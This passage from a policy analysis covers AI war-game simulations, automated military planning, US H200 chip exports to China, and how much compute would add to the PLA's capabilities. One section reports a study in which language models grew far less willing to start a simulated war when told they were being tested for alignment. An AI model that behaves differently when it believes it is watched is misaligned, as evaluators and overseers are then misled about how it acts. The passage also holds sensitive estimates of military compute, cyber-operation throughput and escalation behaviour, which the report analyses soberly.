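GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the scenario. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because it showed restraint and they exploited it. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and became far more willing to use nuclear weapons. An official who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious than it was. However, the games with deadlines also involved different crises, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the crisis.

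Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 35% to 90%. More games would narrow that range. The tournament produced about 780,000 words, or roughly a million tokens. Even if the models read 20 tokens for each one they wrote, sixteen H100s could run about 1,000 such games a day with a 70-billion-parameter model. The models Payne used may be much larger and need more chips, but a government could easily afford them.

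A thousand games would show how these models behave under these rules, but people might behave differently. Payne cites an earlier study of a US-China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own crisis between two nuclear-armed AI players and conclude that nobody yet knows what causes AI escalation. The cause could be the training texts, the wording of the instructions or the rules of the game, and each would need a different remedy.

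### Plans by software and plans by staff

Officers use the term "course of action" for a candidate plan. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, set out how software could produce and test such plans for the South Korean military:

1. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the tasks, the purpose and the limits.
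2. Other models map the terrain and combine reports of enemy units. They estimate where unseen units are from a template of how enemy doctrine arranges its forces.
3. The software generates possible plans for both sides and picks the enemy's most likely one.
4. It plays each friendly plan against that enemy plan, compares the chances of success and the expected losses, and recommends one with an explanation.

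The paper describes a design and includes no test of a working system. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the software's plans may fail if it predicts the enemy's plan wrongly. For instance, their template places enemy command posts on high ground along the main line of attack. An enemy general who knows this could put a command post in a village cellar instead.

The US Air Force has compared software with staff in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, in 2025, AI tools produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A general on the project said that not all the AI plans would work, and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management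 speed and accuracy* reports that the tools were about as accurate as people.

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check 6,000. Better software would have helped more than faster chips. The Air Force reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the algorithm's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

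The third experiment produced the most impressive figures. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48% were viable. The best AI tool took under a minute and reached 97%, as Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Several things favoured the software, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

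- The 97% belongs to the best of several tools, and its developers had carefully reformatted the briefing data for it.
- The organisers deliberately gave the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress.
- Producing options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. "Viable" was also a judgement about a plan that had not been tested against an enemy trying to defeat it. The experiment is good evidence that software can outperform people under time pressure at combining ranges, fuel and timings from about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, but weak evidence about who would win a campaign.

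### A precise answer about the wrong enemy

Running a simulation more times reduces the error from random draws within the model, but not the error from wrong assumptions about the enemy. For example, a plan might succeed 80% of the time against a simulated enemy that always defends the border. If the real enemy is equally likely to defend the border or withdraw into its cities, where the plan would succeed only 30% of the time, the plan's true chance of success is 55%. Ten thousand runs would put it at about 80%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. A million runs would cut the standard error to 0.04 points, but the estimate would still be about 25 points too high.

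Searching through many plans can make a simulator's errors more misleading. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true win rate of 50%, but the simulator misjudges each one by a random error of typically 5 percentage points. The best-looking plan will appear to win about 66% of the time, however many times analysts simulate each plan. With only ten plans, the best would appear to win about 58% of the time. Real plans differ in quality, so the top-ranked one is usually still better than average. But the more plans an army tests, the more the simulator is likely to overstate the top-ranked plan's win rate.

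Language models have a version of this problem too. Chupilkin (*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, 2026) asked 20 current models to act as a leader deciding whether to start a war in 32 scenarios, and to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were "tested for alignment with human values". The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, but civilian casualties became the most important for 12 when it was added.

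The study collected 12,800 answers, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Few military instructions would contain that sentence, and a real leader would have far more information. Still, if one line can change a simulated president's priorities, repeating the game with the same instructions will not show which version of the president resembles the real one.

Extra compute helps analysts test a plan against many different simulated enemies. If the plan fails against only one, they can ask intelligence agencies to look for signs of that enemy, but they cannot use the simulation to estimate how likely they are to face it.

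### Finding options and training officers

A simulation can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong. If an invasion force runs out of fuel on the fourth day in some of the runs, the staff can check the fuel figures themselves, whether it happened in 5% of runs or 50%. A simulation can also turn up a route or a combination of weapons that nobody had considered. An officer in the third DASH experiment told Henley that some of the AI plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

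*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, defends AI simulations of nuclear crises on the ground that tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led to similar conclusions. In the simulations, nuclear use tended to stay limited and decisive victories were rare. The agreement gives the simulations some support, but less than if someone other than the author had run the exercises. Every one of Payne's games had a winner, so the frequency of victory may depend heavily on the rules.

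Training officers requires even less accuracy. Johansson and Riihonen argue that a language model's unpredictability can be useful here, because real adversaries do not always behave logically and officers should practise for unlikely events. The games also need little compute. If 1,000 officers each play one game that uses 500,000 tokens, sixteen H100s can run all the games in about half a day. But if the simulated opponent never backs down, like the models in Payne's games, officers could come to expect the same of real leaders.

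War games are also valuable partly because people play them. An article in War on the Rocks calls their results "human data", because players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview. In 1983, a single American game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) reports that the game shocked participants and helped move US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation was controllable. Ten thousand automated runs might have produced a better estimate of some outcome, but they would not have had that effect on participants.

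### WarMatrix and other programmes

The US Air Force's main project is WarMatrix, which connects existing combat simulations with reinforcement learning, language models and a shared database. The Air Force's briefing slides, *WarMatrix*, put the time for a traditional war game at 12 to 18 months and report that more than 150 users cut the time to develop games and operational plans by 70–80%. A cut of that size would shorten a traditional game to roughly two and a half to five and a half months. The slides list computing speed as a barrier, along with databases, the user interface and secrecy rules. The development plan runs to 2032.

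Other American efforts overlap with this one. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for faster development of AI-aided simulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Defense One (2025) describes a project to help the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific develop campaigns and allocate resources. Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military, proposes a shared war-gaming system in *Agentic Warfare*. The company says the system would need secure compute, approved models and a library of scenarios, among other things.

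Much less is public about China. Two American authors warn in The Washington Times (2026) that the PLA is reorganising around "command brains", while American operational plans take two years to write. They are arguing for faster American adoption of AI, so their warning is weak evidence that such a system works. The PLA has at least shown interest by publishing requests for software to help senior commanders respond to crises.

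### Where chips are the limit

In WarMatrix's first operational use, over two weeks in March 2026, players completed slightly more than six 24-hour moves, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*. A simulator running no faster than real time could nearly have kept up. People presumably spent most of the two weeks planning, arguing and checking results, and more accelerators would not have shortened that work much.

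Compute becomes a serious limit when analysts want many language-model actors and many runs at once. In November 2025, the Air Force asked for AI agents to represent "every entity" in games with tens of thousands of them, though it didn't require each agent to be a language model. The table assumes that each agent is a 70-billion-parameter model that processes 2,000 tokens per simulated hour in a six-day campaign, and that the chips run at 10% of their peak.

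| Language-model actors | Runs | H100s needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 commanders | 100 | 19 |
| 40 commanders | 10,000 | about 1,900 |
| 20,000 units | 1 | about 93 |
| 20,000 units | 10,000 | about 930,000 |

The last job would need one of the largest clusters in the world, but few analysts would want it, because simple rules can control a simulated truck. Simulating 40 commanders with 1,900 chips is a more realistic use of a large shipment. Even so, going from 100 runs to 10,000 only cuts the standard error from 5 percentage points to 0.5, and the uncertainty about how the enemy thinks is probably much larger than either error.

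On balance, computing power limits only a minority of the work in this field, namely games in which language models play many roles and reinforcement learning in complicated games. Elsewhere, armies are more likely to run short of good data, secure networks, experienced players and evidence about the enemy. A newer language model might play a role better, just as newer models are much better at hacking. But while a cyber range shows at once whether an attack worked, researchers have no comparable test of whether a model decides as a particular foreign leader would.

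## What a shipment of chips would add, and the dispute over it

In January 2026 the United States created a legal way to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and analysts estimated that about 890,000 could enter the country this way. That is more than 55,000 times as many chips as the PLA laboratory requested in 2025. By November only a small fraction had reached the mainland. How much such a shipment would strengthen China's armed forces depends on what share of the chips they would get and what they would use instead if Washington refused the sale.

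### The January 2026 rule

Under the October 2022 rule and its revisions, officials refused nearly all exports of such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security now judges applications case by case, provided the exporter certifies that:

- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received;
- the sale will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need;
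- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that military and blacklisted users cannot log in to the chips;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples before export.

The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, North Korea and five other places. Applications to supply a Chinese company's data centre in a country such as Malaysia still face a presumption of denial.

The next day, President Trump added a 25% tariff on the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so sending them through an American laboratory lets the government collect its share as an import tax. This may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

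CNAS considers the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". A Chinese buyer can pass chips on to someone else, and Nvidia cannot see who logs in to them. The rule also relies on companies such as Alibaba to report customers to Washington even when the Communist Party wants them to stay silent.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that his staff had screened buyers, refused some orders and made inspections a condition of purchase. He did not say whether any inspection had taken place, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster.

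The purpose of the policy is also unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) repeats Trump's statement that the sales would "strengthen national security". In the same month, Congress was considering limits on Chinese access to American chips through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that together these send mixed signals about what the United States wants.

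### Where the figure of 890,000 comes from

CNAS produced the estimate, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy repeated it in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. CNAS started from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper family, which includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. It estimated from release dates that two million of these were H200s, and added AMD chips equivalent to another 97,000 H200s. If American customers bought about 85% of this total, they received 1.8 million, half of which is roughly 890,000.

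This figure is a legal ceiling, and it is not firm. The least certain input is the number of H200s sold. If Nvidia had sold only 1.5 million, the ceiling would fall to about 680,000. CNAS estimates that the total would be 2.3 million H200 equivalents if officials licensed every type of chip that meets the rule's technical limits, including the H100. The administration can also change the rule at any time.

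CNAS says 890,000 H200s would provide nearly as much computing power as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. It also says that American computing power has been tripling every year. If OpenAI's grew at that rate, the same shipment would match only about a third of OpenAI's total by the end of 2026.

### What reached China

By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

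By August the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that this meant Hong Kong, which cannot power them.

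Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

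Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October would amount to about 89,000 chips at $27,000 each, the price IFP says Chinese buyers were reportedly offered. This is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong, which would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia may not have booked most of them as sales yet, or the anonymous sources may be wrong. If "several" companies means five, about 50,000 H200s reached the mainland through them, less than 6% of the ceiling.

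### China's other sources of compute

CNAS estimates that Chinese factories will produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026. This is the average of two forecasts, one for 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and the other for 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of the newer 910D. CNAS converted them using total processing performance (TPP), the export-control score, which makes a 910C worth about three-quarters of an H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a lower rating from DeepSeek's researchers, who put the 910C at about 60% of an H100.

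The table puts the main quantities in H200 equivalents. Apart from CNAS's ceiling, the figures are rough conversions.

| Source | H200 equivalents | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling under the January rule | 890,000 | Only the H200 and AMD's MI325X get licences |
| Licensed sales, quarter to 25 October 2026 | about 89,000 | $27,000 a chip |
| Chinese production in 2026 | 230,000 to 560,000 | The two forecasts, taken separately |
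| Huawei processors with parts made in Taiwan | up to 1.1 million | Every part worked |
| Graphics cards ordered in 2026 | up to 900,000 | Each card scores just under 4,800 TPP |

The fourth row is based on a case that researchers uncovered in 2024, in which Huawei had probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each 910C contains two of these chips. Huawei has surely lost some to defects, and may have used many of the rest in processors that are also included in the production forecasts.

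The last row shows an order by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. These cards comply with the export rules, so the dispute over H200s does not affect them. They are less suitable for training large models, but they could run a great many small ones.

Smuggling is harder to estimate. In 2025 CNAS researchers estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Reuters found $3 billion of Chinese projects with restricted Nvidia chips. Even if the chips were the whole cost, that would amount to about 110,000 chips at $27,000 each.

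IAPS says 890,000 H200s would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over a "projected 2026 baseline". That implies a baseline of fewer than 360,000 H200s, which is below CNAS's estimate of what Chinese factories will make in 2026 alone. IAPS therefore seems to be comparing the shipment with one year's new supply rather than with everything China has. If China's installed stock is about 1.5 million H200 equivalents, which is a guess, the shipment would raise it by about 60%.

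### If the military got one per cent

Nobody has published an estimate of the military's share. If it were one per cent of the 890,000 chips, that would be 8,900, slightly more than the generous guess of 8,000 for all the PLA's published requests for American hardware. One per cent could easily be too high for direct purchases, or too low if classified projects rent a lot of computing time from civilian companies.

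The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so the earlier assumptions about sixteen chips carry over:

Tokens per day = chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400 ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second per chip, 10% utilisation and a 70-billion-parameter model, 8,900 chips process about 550 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 5,500 runs of 100 million tokens each, the budget in AISI's cyber-range tests.

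Each row below the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Tokens per day | Runs of 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One per cent, 70 billion active parameters, 10% utilisation | 550 billion | 5,500 |
| Military share of 0.1% | 55 billion | 550 |
| Military share of 5% | 2.7 trillion | 27,000 |
| 37 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| 400 billion active parameters | 96 billion | 960 |
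| 2% utilisation | 110 billion | 1,100 |
| 30% utilisation | 1.6 trillion | 16,000 |

The military gets 19 runs a day if every assumption is set to its lowest value, and about 156,000, roughly 8,000 times as many, if every assumption is set to its highest. Analysts know the number of licensed chips far better than the other inputs, so a precise count of chips does little to narrow the range.

Some tasks could use all 8,900 chips. The chips could run ten attempts to break into each of 10,000 computer networks in 18 days. They could run a war game with 40 language-model commanders 10,000 times in about five hours. In principle, they could also repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in 13 days, although that model dates from 2024 and is now far behind the best models.

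Weapons simulation might gain the most from a share of this size, because the H200, unlike some newer AI chips, is good at 64-bit arithmetic. Together the 8,900 chips have a peak speed of about 0.3 exaflop in general 64-bit arithmetic, which is a ninth of El Capitan's peak and roughly double that of Sierra, El Capitan's predecessor. They would need fast links and suitable software to work as one supercomputer.

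In other uses, the bottlenecks described earlier appear quickly. If one cyber run in a hundred succeeded, 5,500 runs a day would break into more than 20,000 networks a year, and no intelligence service has the staff to exploit that many. At 30% utilisation, the chips could have a large model examine about 19,000 video feeds once a second, but that capacity would be useful only if the PLA had that many feeds worth watching.

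Far fewer chips arrived. One per cent of 89,000 is 890 chips, enough for 550 runs a day. That is still a serious capability for a cyber unit, but 890 chips are far too few to transform an army.

### Months gained through civilian models

The other 99% of the chips could also help the military if civilian companies use them to train better models that the PLA then downloads. One way to measure this effect is in months of AI progress.

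*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed public models had already reached. The best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November. No open model had beaten it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

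Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. With that lag, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Leaked test questions could explain the difference. If they do, the private tests are the better guide to military uses.

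Kimi K3.1 Pro is useful evidence of what Chinese developers can do without a large shipment. Few H200s had reached the mainland when it came out, yet it was about two months behind by Raschka's measure. Its small lag doesn't show that American hardware is irrelevant, because Chinese developers had other resources, including chips abroad, smuggled chips and the outputs of American models. But a gap of two to four months leaves little for extra H200s to close, unless they would let Chinese companies take the lead. If the true lag is eight to ten months, extra H200s could close more of it.

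A rough calculation gives the possible size of the gain. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose that better methods add another factor of three, so that a year of progress is worth a 15-fold increase in compute. If a shipment multiplies the compute of Chinese developers by k, then:

Months gained = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(15)

The value of k depends on how much compute they already have.

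| Chips added | Starting from 390,000 H200 equivalents | Starting from 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 890,000 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 89,000 | 4 weeks | 8 days |

The second column is probably closer to the truth, because developers can also use chips they bought in earlier years. Both columns assume that companies use the same fraction of their chips for training as before. That fraction might fall if companies have many customers waiting to be served. IAPS calculates that DeepSeek could serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. However, Chinese officials reportedly want companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference, which would increase the gain.

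Revenue from serving customers could also pay for the next model. Nathan Lambert expects the long-term gap between open and closed models to depend more on economics than on ability (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026).

The value of two months depends on the task. Simple image detection gains almost nothing, but in cyber operations two months can occasionally determine whether an agent gets through a network at all, as the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range suggests.

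### What the military would use instead

If Washington refused the shipment, the PLA could still use its existing machines, claim time on civilian clusters, or buy Chinese or smuggled chips. The shipment's military value is only what the H200s would add beyond the best of these alternatives.

Chinese chips could fairly easily replace a one-per-cent share, or 8,900 H200s. Matching those would take about 11,700 Ascend 910Cs by the export-control score, or 14,800 if DeepSeek's 60% figure is right. That is 2–5% of the 910Cs in the two forecasts for 2026. A government that puts its military first could reserve that many for it, leaving fewer for civilian customers.

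The grey market is another option. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year before. At that rate, 8,900 chips would cost about 6.7 billion yuan ($940 million), compared with $240 million at the price Nvidia reportedly offered. The extra $700 million is a lot for a laboratory but small for an armed force with an official annual budget of about 1.8 trillion yuan. However, there may not be that many chips for sale on the grey market.

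Whether a refusal hurts China's military therefore depends on the military's priority over other Chinese buyers. If it has first claim on the country's computing power, it already has what it needs, and extra H200s go to civilian companies. If its institutes have to bid against everyone else, a national shortage leaves them with fewer chips too. The public tenders, which have small budgets and involve commercial resellers, are consistent with the second case. However, they come from ordinary units and universities, and a classified weapons programme may be treated very differently.

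### Huang and Zhou

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued in 2025 that the PLA did not need American chips because China already had plenty of computing power. He also said the PLA could not rely on them because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Huang had a commercial interest in saying this, but part of his argument is sound. The PLA could find a few thousand accelerators elsewhere, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports show that it takes the risk of depending on American chips seriously.

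The point about reliability is weaker. It applies to a missile that has to stay in production for 20 years, but a laboratory that wants sixteen chips for a three-year project faces much less risk, because an installed H200 keeps working after Washington stops exports. PLA units have kept requesting Nvidia chips for years after the first controls, so many of them evidently think the risk is worth taking.

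Zhou Chenming argues that the PLA's active weapons mostly use old 28- and 45-nanometre chips. His argument concerns only the weapons themselves, which refusing a shipment of H200s would not change. The evidence from Ukraine suggests the same is true of newer drones.

Zhou's observation rules out one way the shipment could matter, but it doesn't cover weapons design, cyber operations or other work in data centres.

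### Allen, CSET and Heim

Gregory Allen argued on NPR in December that American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*). His argument rests on the premise that the best AI requires enormous numbers of advanced chips. Many commentators say DeepSeek disproves this, because training its V3 model would have cost only about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. In congressional testimony, Allen called that conclusion wrong, though he granted some merit to the claim that export controls had failed to restrain China's AI companies.

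Allen is right that $5.6 million is a misleading price for a frontier model, since it leaves out failed experiments, staff and the chips needed to serve users. Chinese developers also say they are short of compute, and a tripling of grey-market prices suggests they are telling the truth. But the argument that frontier AI leads to military superiority also assumes that the PLA would be noticeably weaker with models a few months older. That is plausible for cyber operations, but nobody has shown it for most of the other uses.

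McFaul and Bresnick at Georgetown's CSET reach a similar conclusion, but their argument doesn't depend on frontier AI. They argue that the PLA takes its models from civilian companies, so chips that help those companies also help the PLA. Another CSET study, which CNAS cites, supports this link by showing that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from the PLA were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

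This argument holds even if the military has first claim on chips, because a refusal would still leave the civilian developers with fewer. However, it applies only to the months that a refusal would add to their lag.

Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, puts more weight on quantity. In a 2025 commentary for the research organisation RAND, he accepted that Chinese models were catching up but argued that America's real advantage was its total compute, which determines how many users and AI agents a country can serve. Even a model that everyone can download is more useful to those with enough chips to run a million copies.

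For military purposes, this is a claim about throughput, and it holds where there is plenty of work to do and software can check the results. Chinese chips would not fully replace the lost H200s, because production is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, on which one of the two forecasts rests, and extra demand cannot quickly relieve it. China as a whole would have less compute, but it is again uncertain whose work would be cut. The country might run fewer chatbots and shopping assistants while the PLA ran as many agents as before.

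FDD makes the boldest claim, that even small sales could directly close a gap for China's military. A shipment of 890 chips would do that only for particular units. FDD's better argument is that sales relieve the pressure on Chinese companies while Huawei builds up production, after which Beijing can stop buying. CSIS, Gregory Allen's institution, accepts in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. If they succeed, refusing to sell China chips will hurt it much less in 2029 than in 2026.

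The chips will remain useful for some of that time. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* notes that companies have used earlier generations to train frontier models for about four years, and the H200 came out in 2024.

### Chatham House and the case for smaller models

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, disputes that chips are a permanent chokepoint for AI. Its reasons are that smugglers get round the controls, developers find ways to do more with less compute, and countries benefit from AI by spreading it widely, often as small models for particular jobs.

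The commentary is about AI in general, but its last reason applies well to much military work. Detectors, speech recognition and drone guidance already run on modest hardware. If the US government blocked the shipment, a PLA unit using these tools would run the same small models on the chips it already had and lose little or nothing.

Efficiency is a less complete answer. Chatham House's main example, a DeepSeek model, was trained on thousands of American H800s. Better methods also help an army with many chips as much as one with few. If the amount of work the same hardware can do triples every year, a unit left with a third of the chips after a refusal will need about a year to reach the output it would have had at the start with all of them. That delay may not matter for a fixed job, but in a contest the side with more chips will also have increased its output by then.

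Chatham House would keep export controls and add limits on the compute available for training powerful models, on who can use a model and at what scale, and on access through the cloud. Those limits would matter more than whether the chips are shipped when spies use an American company's model through its own service, as in the campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025.
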